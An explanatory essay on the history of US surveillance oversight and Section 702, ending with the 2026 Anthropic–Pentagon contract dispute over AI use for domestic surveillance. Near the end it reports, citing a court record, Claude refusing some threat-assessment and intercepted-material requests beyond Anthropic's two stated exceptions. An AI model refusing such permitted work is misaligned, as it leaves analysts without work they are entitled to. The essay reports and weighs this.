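Since the 1940s, US agencies have many times conducted surveillance that broke the rules or that no rules covered. Judges and congressional committees uncovered some cases. Others became public because an insider talked to a reporter, and one because activists burgled an FBI office. These cases suggest who might notice an AI system reading Anna's mail for the wrong reasons, and how many years that might take.

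### The Army, the FBI and the Church Committee

In January 1970 Christopher Pyle, a former captain who had taught at the Army's intelligence school, revealed in the Washington Monthly that nearly 1,000 plainclothes Army investigators were tracking political protests across the country. The Army had started the program, CONUS Intelligence (short for "continental United States"), in the mid-1960s to prepare for riots, and eventually had files on an estimated 100,000 civilians. More than 100 former agents backed up Pyle's account. Senator Sam Ervin held hearings in 1971. The Pentagon restricted the work and told the Army to destroy the files.

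Some of the people the Army had watched went to court. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that they could not sue, because they could show only that the surveillance discouraged them from speaking freely.

COINTELPRO, the FBI's secret campaign to disrupt groups it considered subversive, began in 1956 with the Communist Party. Agents forged letters, tried to break up marriages and got people fired. In 1964 the FBI sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself. On 8 March 1971 eight activists broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and mailed the files they stole to newspapers and members of Congress. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, closed the programme the next month. One stolen page contained the word COINTELPRO, but nobody outside the FBI knew what it meant until an NBC reporter, Carl Stern, sued for the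 records and won the first of them in December 1973.

A year later Seymour Hersh reported in the New York Times that the CIA had kept files on at least 10,000 Americans. In response, the Senate set up a special committee in January 1975 under Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat, with subpoena powers and a large staff. The committee found two NSA programmes that the public had never heard of.

Under SHAMROCK, three telegraph companies gave the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams, starting in August 1945. Analysts eventually picked out about 150,000 a month to read. Very few people at the agency knew about the arrangement, and the companies relied on assurances that defence secretaries had given them in the 1940s. The Church Committee's staff found an early clue in CIA documents. The defence secretary ended SHAMROCK in May 1975, while the committee was starting to ask about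 it.

Under MINARET, the FBI, the CIA and other agencies gave the NSA watch lists of names to look for in the international messages it intercepted. The practice began in 1967, and the lists included about 1,650 American names over the life of the program. Documents declassified in 2013 showed that the names included King, Muhammad Ali and Senator Church. Attorney General Elliot Richardson stopped the practice in October 1973, after a criminal case led his department to look into it. The public learned of it two years later, when the NSA's director testified to the committee.

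Church said on television in August 1975 that if a dictator ever took over, the NSA's technology could let him impose total tyranny. His committee finished its work in April 1976. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee that year, and the House followed in 1977. FISA, which required the government to get a court order before wiretapping people in the United States for intelligence, became law in 1978.

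### Stellar Wind

In October 2001, President Bush bypassed that court by secretly authorising the NSA to intercept international calls and emails it linked to terrorism, including those of people inside the United States, and to collect phone and internet metadata in bulk. Outside the executive branch, the FISA Court's presiding judge and a few congressional leaders knew about the programme, called Stellar Wind, but could not discuss it with most of their colleagues.

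In March 2004 Jack Goldsmith, who ran the Justice Department's legal advice office, concluded that he could not defend the bulk collection of internet metadata. Attorney General John Ashcroft was in hospital, and his deputy, James Comey, refused to approve the programme's renewal. Two White House officials went to the hospital to get Ashcroft's signature, but he refused. President George W. Bush renewed the programme anyway. He agreed to change it after Comey, FBI director Robert Mueller and several others prepared to resign.

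The NSA stopped collecting the internet metadata, but in July the FISA Court's presiding judge approved the collection under a different legal theory. The refusal forced the White House to get a court's permission but interrupted the collection for only about four months. The public learned nothing of it because everyone involved kept it secret.

Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, called the New York Times in 2004. The Times held the story for about a year at the government's request and printed it on 16 December 2005. Congress then changed the law to allow much of what the NSA had been doing. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) recounts how a temporary law of August 2007 let the NSA target foreigners abroad without individual court orders, and how Section 702 replaced it in 2008. The 2008 law added some protection for Americans, including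 a ban on targeting a foreigner as a pretext for reading an American's messages. It also shielded the phone companies from lawsuits over their earlier help.

### Snowden and the telephone records

On 5 June 2013, the Guardian published the first document from Snowden, a court order that made a Verizon company hand over its customers' call records. More than a dozen judges had approved such orders, and Congress's intelligence committees had known about the collection for years.

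Senator Wyden had also known, but secrecy rules allowed him only to hint at it. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, then the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said "No, sir", and then "not wittingly", which Wyden knew was false.

The leak let ordinary courts examine the programme. In December 2013 a judge in Washington found it probably unconstitutional, and 11 days later a judge in New York found it lawful. An appeals court overruled the New York judge in 2015. In 2020 another appeals court found that the collection had been illegal in the case of Moalin, the San Diego taxi driver, but left his conviction in place. Besides ending bulk collection, the USA Freedom Act required the government to publish the FISA Court's significant opinions in some form. It also let the court hear more often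 from an *amicus*, an outside lawyer who can argue against the government.

### The FBI's improper searches

One of those opinions, which the FISA Court wrote in April 2022 and the government released in May 2023, revealed the largest known misuse of Section 702. The Washington Post reported more than 278,000 improper FBI searches. Agents had searched for 133 people arrested during the George Floyd protests in 2020. An analyst had also searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The Justice Department later found that only eight of those search terms had enough of a link to foreign influence to justify a search. The Brennan Center also lists members of Congress, journalists and political commentators among the people searched for.

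Justice Department auditors found these searches and reported them to the court. Many were unintentional, because until the summer of 2021 the FBI's system searched Section 702 data unless an agent opted out. The FBI then changed the default.

PCLOB reports that searches for Americans fell by 93 percent, from 3,171,012 in the first half of 2021 to 223,041 in the second half. Almost all of the first-half searches came from a few batches that one user ran to find possible American victims of a Russian hacking campaign. The new default probably helped, but most of the drop occurred because that user had finished those searches.

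### Who found out first

| Programme | Who knew | Time before the public knew | What exposed it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army files on civilians | Army intelligence and agencies that received its reports | About 4 years | Pyle, a former Army captain, in 1970 | The Pentagon restricted the work and ordered the Army to destroy the files |
| COINTELPRO | FBI leaders and agents | About 15 years | Burglars and the newspapers that printed the stolen files, in 1971 | Hoover closed it |
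| SHAMROCK | A few NSA officials and telegraph executives | 30 years | The Church Committee, in 1975 | The defence secretary ended it, and Congress passed FISA |
| MINARET | The NSA and the agencies that supplied names | 8 years | The Church Committee, in 1975 | The attorney general had already stopped it, and Congress passed FISA |
| Stellar Wind | The White House, some officials, one judge at a time and a few congressional leaders | 4 years | Tamm and other sources, through the New York Times, in 2005 | Congress legalised much of it |
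| Telephone records | The NSA, the FISA Court and the intelligence committees | 7 years under court orders | Snowden, in 2013 | Congress ended bulk collection |
| FBI searches | The FBI, the Justice Department and the FISA Court | About 3 years for the 2020 searches | Justice Department auditors and the FISA Court, in an opinion released in 2023 | The FBI changed its system, and Congress required approval before each search |

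Insiders or the press first exposed four of the seven, if the burglars' files count as a press disclosure. Formal overseers exposed the other three. Adding the FBI's filter tool, which Justice Department officials discovered in 2024, would make the count four each.

Each group found the same number of abuses, but of different kinds. The Justice Department and the FISA Court caught the FBI breaking rules inside a programme they already supervised. No permanent overseer revealed to the public a programme whose existence was secret, even when some of them knew about it. The Church Committee did expose secret programmes, but the Senate had created it for that purpose after a newspaper story. The list includes only exposed abuses, so it can't show how often every check failed.

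Pyle, Tamm and Snowden all learned through their jobs what they later revealed. If an agency gave those jobs to software, the public would depend more on courts, Congress and watchdogs.

### The FISA Court

The FISA Court is the strongest of those overseers, because the government needs its approval every year and the court can order changes. From 1979 to 2012 it rejected only about a dozen of nearly 34,000 surveillance applications, and critics often call it a rubber stamp. But that count leaves out applications the government changed or withdrew after judges objected. The court's presiding judge told senators in 2013 that about 24 percent of applications over a three-month period had needed substantive changes.

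A more serious weakness is that the court learns most of what it knows from the agencies it supervises. In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers told it that since 2006 the NSA had been comparing new phone records every day with a list of numbers, which by then held 17,835. Only 1,935 of them met the suspicion test the court had set, and the NSA had described the practice wrongly in its reports. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the NSA had broken the programme's privacy rules so often that they had "never functioned effectively". The NSA explained that no single person there had fully understood how the system worked. That system only matched phone numbers, so a judge would have even more trouble checking an agency's description of a language model.

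The court now hears more often from someone other than the government. Under the 2024 reforms, at least one amicus must take part in each yearly review of Section 702. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on a legal blog that supports the programme, credits an amicus with persuading the court to limit what border officials may learn about Americans when the NSA helps vet foreign travellers. Members of Congress can attend some proceedings, but they and the Justice Department disagree about the restrictions on their access. An amicus sees only what the government discloses, and the public has to wait for opinions such as the one of March 2026.

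### Why most people can't sue

Ordinary courts could check the agencies, but a person can sue only with *standing*, meaning a concrete injury that the court can remedy. Amnesty International and a group of lawyers, journalists and activists challenged Section 702 on the day it became law in 2008. They worked with people abroad who were likely targets, and some had started flying to meetings instead of talking by phone. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled against them 5–4. The majority held that they were guessing that the government would intercept their messages, and that they could not create standing by spending money to avoid surveillance they merely feared.

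Anna would have the same difficulty, because the only proof that the NSA holds her letters is in its own classified files. The American Civil Liberties Union overcame this difficulty in the phone records case because it was a customer of the Verizon company named in Snowden's document.

In *Clapper*, the government assured the justices that someone could still challenge the law, because prosecutors had to tell defendants when they used evidence from Section 702. But the Justice Department had not been telling defendants whose cases relied on that evidence indirectly. It started in October 2013, after its own top courtroom lawyer objected. Hasbajrami, the Brooklyn resident whose case produced the ruling against warrantless searches, was told only after he had pleaded guilty and been sentenced. Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the court in his case was the first to find such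 a warrant requirement, and that the case was on its second appeal in March 2026.

Standing doctrine therefore prevents nearly everyone except a few criminal defendants from challenging surveillance in court. Someone like Anna, whom an agency reads about but never charges, has almost no way to bring a case.

### The intelligence committees

The committees that grew out of Church's inquiry can see secret programmes, control budgets and call officials to testify, but their members can't easily tell anyone what they learn. The Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in Congress, but a member who revealed a secret could lose access to classified material or even a seat on the committee. Wyden's exchange with Clapper shows how little a critic in the minority can do under these limits.

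Members also depend on the agencies for information and may come to share their views. Banner and Backbone reports that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, calls Section 702 the "most rigorously overseen" intelligence programme. He has a case. In a fact sheet, the committee's Democrats credit the 2024 law with more than 50 reforms, and they also admit that the FBI's record had been poor. But the public can't easily check his judgement, because by November 2026 the attorney general and the intelligence director had sent Congress the four latest compliance reports without declassifying any of them.

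The agencies have even monitored their overseers. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that five CIA employees had improperly accessed computers that Senate staff were using to investigate the agency's torture of prisoners. The CIA's director apologised, and the Justice Department did not prosecute anyone.

### Inspectors general

Inspectors general work inside the agencies they investigate and can read files that outsiders can't. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The FISA Court had approved all four applications. Horowitz then looked at 29 other applications. The FBI could not produce the supporting file for four of them, and the other 25 all had apparent errors or poorly supported facts. A judge can't find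 mistakes like these by reading only the application, without the evidence behind it.

Inspectors general have little protection from the president. In January 2025, Trump fired about 17 of them in one night, including the Pentagon's. That September, a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law by giving Congress no notice or reasons, but she did not reinstate the inspectors general who had sued.

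Whistleblowers who use this channel also take a risk. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, helped the Pentagon's inspector general investigate an NSA programme he considered wasteful and a threat to privacy. He later spoke to a reporter, and the government charged him under the Espionage Act. The case collapsed in 2011, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. Tamm, who had gone straight to the press, was never charged. Snowden still faces charges and lives in Russia.

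### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board after 2025

The board that judged the telephone programme nearly useless in 2014 no longer has enough members to vote. Trump removed its three Democrats in January 2025, leaving only Beth Williams, a Republican. According to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, a federal court ruled the removals unlawful and ordered reinstatement. The government appealed, and the appeals court put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to fire officials at independent agencies.

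In April 2026, with Section 702 about to expire, the board published a staff report that called the programme one of the country's most valuable intelligence tools. The full board had approved the project in December 2024 but never voted on the finished report. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reported that civil liberties groups questioned the report's validity. The Cato Institute calls it a solo publication by Williams, and Wyden complained that it left out a secret legal interpretation he had warned about.

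The report contains useful facts, some of them awkward for the government. It shows that the FBI's searches about politicians, journalists, religious figures and similar groups rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI had not formally studied why, but suggested operational need and better training. The report lacks the disagreement that made earlier ones persuasive. The majority behind the 2023 recommendation went against the Biden administration, as Tucker reported, and against two of their colleagues, whereas in 2026 there was no colleague who could write a dissent.

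### Compliance above 99 percent

The government's best argument is that the reforms worked. The main figures come from PCLOB:

| Measure | Period | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| NSA choice of targets | 2021 to 2024 | At least 99.82% |
| FBI choice of targets | 2021 to 2024 | At least 99.96% |
| FBI searches for Americans, all rules | April 2024 to April 2025 | 98.66% |
| FBI searches for Americans, reason for the search only | April 2024 to April 2025 | 99.3% |

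These are good results, and the last two are more reliable than older figures because the Justice Department now audits every search that the FBI identifies as being for an American. It used to sample 20 to 30 field offices, and one person could distort the result. In the six months to May 2024, the error rate for all FBI searches was 5.29 percent, but it would have been 1.61 percent without one confused analyst. An improper search can be as harmless as a typing error. If the 98.66 percent compliance rate held for the 7,413 search terms the FBI used in 2025, only about 100 would have broken a rule.

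The staff report even raises the concern that the rules now deter too much. Justice Department officials think long forms, constant audits and fear of punishment may stop agents from running searches that could reveal a threat.

Critics, including Goitein (2026) in testimony to Congress, reply that the FBI has not tracked all its searches, so the true number may be much higher. The staff report supports them more than its tone suggests, since its figures cover only searches "identified by FBI" and leave out the early use of the filter tool. The FBI now records each use of the tool as a set of separate searches, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. The staff thought the old version posed little risk to privacy, because its results usually overlapped with those of the agent's first search. But an agent who gets 5,000 of Rui's messages may not notice Anna's until the filter picks them out.

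PCLOB also mentions anecdotal evidence that some FBI staff read through Section 702 data by hand to avoid running a search. PCLOB treats this as a waste of time, but it also means that an agent could read Anna's letters without adding to the count of searches. Nobody has shown that such reading is common, so the published rates probably reflect a real improvement in the searches they cover, but they don't measure how often the FBI looks at Americans' messages.

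### How Section 702 lapsed

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Republican leaders in the House wanted to extend it with few or no changes, but members of both parties wanted agents to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans. The House had rejected that requirement in 2024 in a 212–212 tie. Newsmax's *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (2026) reports that House leaders did not allow a vote on it this time.

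| Date in 2026 | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April | Extend the law for five years, or for 18 months without changes | Both failed in the House, and Congress passed a ten-day extension |
| 29 April | Extend it for three years, with lawyers approving FBI searches and prison for deliberate misuse | Passed the House by 235 to 191 |
| 30 April | A second short extension | Passed the House by 261 to 111 and ran until 12 June |
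| 5 June | Take up the House's three-year bill | Failed in the Senate by 47 to 52 |
| 12 June | None | The law expired |

The House had tied its three-year extension to an unrelated ban on a government digital currency, which the Senate would not accept (KIOS, *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan*, 2026). Trump made a deal harder by choosing Bill Pulte, a loyal housing official, to run ODNI temporarily. Democratic support for the law collapsed (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026), though some later returned.

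*Section 702*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues against requiring a warrant to search for an American's messages. It compares such a search to the FBI asking the IRS for the tax return of someone it suspects of tax fraud. The comparison partly works against the argument, because federal law requires the FBI to get a judge's order before obtaining a tax return to investigate most other crimes, even though the government already holds the return.

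### Why collection continues

The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that, under the terms of the expired law, any order or directive in force on 12 June stays valid until its own expiry date. The FISA Court had approved a year of collection in March, so the NSA can continue collecting until 17 March 2027. The court keeps its authority over that collection. Companies keep their protection from lawsuits, and a company that refuses to help can still face a contempt ruling. The court upheld a similar arrangement in 2008, when a provider resisted after the temporary law of 2007 expired.

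The Congressional Research Service expects that, if Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target from next March, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or works for one. In 2025 the government had nearly 600 times as many targets under Section 702 as under orders of that kind. The FISA Court could not handle so many cases, so the NSA would have to drop most of those targets or find another way to reach them. A week before Section 702 lapsed, two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. Such an order could move some of the collection outside the court's supervision, which would leave Americans with less protection than they had under Section 702.

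Supporters of a quick renewal also warn that officials may run out of time to get new court orders. Goitein disagrees, telling The American Prospect that applying for new certifications would extend the old ones until the court ruled.

### The defence bill

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take over in January. Himes wants to renew the law before then, even though his own party will have the majority. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Himes expects the new Congress to pass "a very different 702". Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, proposed attaching the renewal to the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence bill that Congress nearly always passes. Clayton, Attorney General Todd Blanche and the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, wrote to congressional leaders that delay would endanger Americans at home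 and troops abroad.

A coalition of 27 groups objected to the plan on 12 November because members who wanted a warrant requirement would have to reject the entire defence bill to vote for one. The top Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee also opposed the plan. Wyden told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) points out that the groups ask for warrants only for searches about Americans, so a warrant requirement would not help Rui.

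By 4 December the effort had produced no result. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that on 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first step towards a vote on a large spending bill that might include the defence bill. Nobody had yet published the spending bill's text. Bloomberg's *US government shutdown talks intensify as Democrats seek limits* describes the war with Iran as the main obstacle in the talks. Neither report mentions Section 702. Government funding runs out on 11 December, so a decision on the spending bill should come soon.

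### Britain and the European Union

British law gives judges an earlier role than Section 702 does. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister signs a warrant for interception and a senior judge must approve it before it takes effect, except in urgent cases. This "double lock" applies to warrants against one person and to warrants for bulk collection. Anyone with some reason to suspect surveillance can also complain to a special tribunal without proving that it happened. Someone in Anna's position in Britain would therefore not face the obstacle the Supreme Court created in *Clapper*.

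Snowden's documents led to the main European ruling. In *Big Brother Watch v. UK* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights examined the system that Britain had used before the 2016 law. It accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk, but found that Britain had violated the right to privacy in three ways:

- A minister had approved the bulk warrants, with no independent body involved.
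- The applications did not describe the kinds of search terms that analysts would use.
- Analysts did not need prior approval within the agency for search terms linked to a particular person.

Approval by a judge has limits too. In January 2023 the British tribunal ruled that MI5, the domestic security service, had stored intercepted data unlawfully for years without telling its overseers. Judges had approved warrants without knowing that MI5 was breaking the rules on what it collected. Walton had faced much the same problem with the NSA in 2009.

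The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the software itself. It bans some uses, such as scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and sets strict conditions for many police systems. But it exempts AI that a government uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. Police in Lisbon would have to follow the act if they used a model to judge how likely Rui was to commit a crime, but an intelligence service doing the same for national security would not. Human rights law would still apply to how the service intercepted his messages, but the *Big Brother Watch* judgment sets no standard for how accurate the model must be.

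## The dispute over AI companies' limits on surveillance

Congress has not decided how an agency may use a language model with purchased data on millions of Americans. In early 2026 the question came up in a contract negotiation instead. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance inside the United States, but the Pentagon did not accept that a supplier could set that limit.

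### How the talks failed

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, started using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy for government customers. In July, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In September, the Pentagon demanded the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then gave up all its restrictions except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that kill without human involvement. The March and September dates come from Anthropic's later court petition, which The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises.

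Much of the public account of the final week comes from reports in the New York Times and the Atlantic, which relied partly on unnamed sources. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown* combines these reports. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and might also use the Defense Production Act to force its cooperation.

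Amodei publicly refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. He accepted that the department makes military decisions and could choose another supplier.

On the Friday morning, the Pentagon reportedly agreed to drop phrases such as "as appropriate", which had weakened its promises in earlier drafts. The two sides still disagreed about bulk data on Americans. According to the Times, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, wanted permission to collect and process unclassified commercial data, including people's locations and browsing histories. The Atlantic also listed chatbot queries, search histories and credit card transactions, which a model could compare with one another.

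Anthropic reportedly countered by offering to let the NSA use its models on classified material collected under FISA. In return, it asked the Pentagon for a legally binding guarantee that the models would not be used on unclassified commercial data about Americans, but the Pentagon refused.

The offer was surprising from a company worried about surveillance, because FISA material includes letters like Anna's to Rui. But Anthropic was apparently willing to help where a court oversees the searches. The FISA Court supervises how agencies search those letters, whereas they can use a weather app's records without any judge's supervision. Amodei's statement supports "lawful foreign intelligence" work but doesn't mention the offer.

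At 3:47 p.m., while the talks continued, Trump announced that federal agencies would stop working with Anthropic within six months. At 5:14 Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had never used against an American firm. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called Michael two days earlier about a deal for his own company, and they settled the last details that night.

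### Two designations and two courts

On 4 March Hegseth sent Anthropic formal notices under two different laws, and the company challenged each in a different court.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on adversaries who may sabotage or subvert government systems | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, on anyone who could deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology |
| Ruling | Unlawful (Judge Rita Lin, August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026) |
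| Free speech claim | The government violated the First Amendment | The exclusion followed from a refusal of contract terms, not from Anthropic's opinions |
| Latest known position | In effect in late September | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

Lin found that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no real basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

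ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion for the Washington court, which found "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acted nobly. He wrote that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would use them to stop Claude from doing national security work. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and forbid contractors to use it in their Pentagon work, but it doesn't ban Claude from the rest of the government.

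Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress did not have in mind a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Her objection has force because the majority took "manipulate" to mean roughly "arrange, operate, or control". Every company that builds safeguards into a model, including OpenAI, controls it in that sense.

Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on 13 October, complaining of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and saying that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny (2026), *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The majority had treated any procedural failures as harmless because they would not have changed Hegseth's decision. The government opposed the petition on 18 November (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later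 the petition was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

### What the contract words allow

OpenAI published part of its agreement the day after Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes both the first version and an amendment announced on 2 March. The first version allowed use for "all lawful purposes" but ruled out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". An agency could have argued that monitoring under any rules at all was not "unconstrained", and that data sold by brokers were not "private". SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Axios, noted the gap about broker data.

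Some OpenAI employees questioned the deal in public, and some customers switched to Claude. The amendment followed within days, although the two sides had not formally signed it as of 3 March, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026). Under its main sentence, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". A second sentence extends the ban to "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

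Amodei's statement calls Anthropic's exception "mass domestic surveillance" and doesn't define it, but he gives an example. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. The two bans differ more than they first appear to:

| Possible use | Anthropic's exception | OpenAI's amended clause |
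|---|---|---|
| Searching everyone's purchased location histories for protesters | Forbidden, since it is close to Amodei's own example | Forbidden, if the data count as "personal or identifiable" |
| Following Anna alone with purchased data | Probably allowed, because one person is not a "mass" | Forbidden on its face |
| Reading Anna's letters because the NSA targets Rui | Allowed as lawful foreign intelligence | Probably allowed, because nobody set out to monitor Anna |
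| Asking which people in Section 702 data will attend protests linked to a foreign group | Open to argument | Open to argument, since the analyst could claim to be looking for foreigners' supporters |
| Following the Portuguese student downstairs with purchased data | Probably allowed | Allowed, since she is neither a US person nor a US national |

OpenAI's clause is therefore better for a single American. Its weak words are "intentionally" and "deliberate", which would matter most when a model searches a large collection and finds Americans it wasn't looking for. "Identifiable" could also cause trouble, because an agency might claim that a file of advertising numbers and coordinates identifies nobody, although an analyst could match Anna's name to her phone in four steps.

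The clause also opens with "Consistent with applicable laws". A court could read that as a reminder to obey the law, or as limiting the ban to surveillance that is already illegal. On the second reading, the clause would add very little. OpenAI says its contract locks in today's legal standards even if the law later changes. But the published text cites only one document by the date of a particular version, the Pentagon's January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. It cites the two surveillance statutes only by the years Congress first passed them, 1947 and 1978. If the contract locks in those statutes as they stand today, it must do so in a clause that hasn't been published.

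OpenAI added that the department would not use its services in Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA without a new agreement. While that commitment holds, it protects Anna's letters better than any definition of surveillance. But it doesn't rule out a later deal. The Intercept (2026) also found that the company's "muddled messaging" about the changes raised more doubts than it settled.

It is unclear from the published documents why the Pentagon accepted a clause on purchased data from OpenAI three days after reportedly refusing Anthropic a guarantee on the same subject. The public backlash had made the issue more damaging in the meantime. The Pentagon may also have preferred OpenAI's wording, which leaves more room for interpretation, or Michael may have preferred Altman to Amodei, whom he had called a "liar" with a "God-complex".

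Amodei wrote in February that the department would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use". If the department kept to that rule, all eight companies in its May deals for classified networks accepted that condition. OpenAI says it asked the department to offer the same terms to every lab, but that doesn't show that the other companies requested or received OpenAI's surveillance clause.

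### Memorandum 11

On 5 June 2026 President Trump made the Pentagon's position in this dispute policy for every national security agency. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to give their staff the most advanced models "without delay" and to buy from several suppliers. It also gave them 120 days, until 3 October, to start exchanging data and models across separate secure networks, but it doesn't specify which data.

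ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026) cites reports that the NSA is setting up an AI mission centre, which should be fully working in January 2027, and that the CIA has opened an office to deal with companies.

The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system their missions depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule has a good purpose, since a supplier that switched off a model during a rescue could get people killed. But a safeguard that blocks a surveillance request also prevents use of the system. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards and can update them. The memorandum might allow that if the government has approved the arrangement, but an agency could also cite the rule to demand that OpenAI remove the safeguards.

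Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They may grant exceptions of up to a year but must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. The policies include a ban on "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", so in theory an agency should also drop a company that helped it spy illegally, though the official who had to cancel the contract might be the one who ordered the spying.

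That ban does not address Amodei's objection to surveillance that is currently legal. Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026) argues that a ban on unlawful use gives little protection if the executive branch decides what is lawful. Anna could not sue under the memorandum, because it creates no rights enforceable in court. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the memorandum's language on privacy as "lip service".

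President Biden's 2024 memorandum and framework were more specific than Trump's, which replaced them. They barred agencies from using AI to profile or track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights such as free speech. An inspector could have tested the protest prompt against that rule. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) also required agencies to catalogue and monitor their high-impact uses of AI and to train the staff responsible. But a later president could repeal these rules with a signature, as Trump did.

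The new memorandum gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a replacement policy for governing AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements. A classified annex was due on the same date. As of early December, the policy does not appear to have been published. Officials may have missed the deadline or issued the policy without publishing it. Either way, the public can't tell which uses of AI an agency must now record or what it must test before letting a model read Americans' data.

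### Whether a company should have a veto

The Pentagon's best argument is that an AI company doesn't have the right to decide where the limits are. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove Amodei if he draws the line in the wrong place. A company could also refuse for much worse reasons. For example, an executive with a factory in Portugal might not want his model used against Portuguese arms brokers. Altman partly agrees with the Pentagon, saying that OpenAI doesn't want a say over particular lawful military actions.

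The government also needs tools that work when officials depend on them. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an article sympathetic to the Pentagon, the court record describes Claude refusing some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. An analyst reading a terrorist's mail can't use a model that refuses to process violent messages. Anthropic built a version called Claude Gov to handle more of this work. These refusals went well beyond Anthropic's two exceptions, which makes the Pentagon's worry about reliability more understandable.

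Anthropic's side replies that the law has not kept up with the technology well enough to settle the matter. The Supreme Court has not ruled on data the government buys, and Congress wrote the search rules for analysts who type in names. "Any lawful use" therefore includes things that no legislature considered allowing a machine to do. They argue that a company's refusal gives Congress and the courts time to address these uses, and that the government loses no power because it can still pass a law or hire another company.

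The dispute gives some evidence of how long one company's refusal can delay the Pentagon's access to capable AI. The Pentagon had a replacement for Anthropic within hours, so the delay was very short. But the dispute became public, and within three days OpenAI had a clause on purchased data that its first contract lacked. Anthropic's refusal therefore improved a competitor's terms, at least on paper. Another refusal might not have the same effect, now that other companies have seen what happened to Anthropic.

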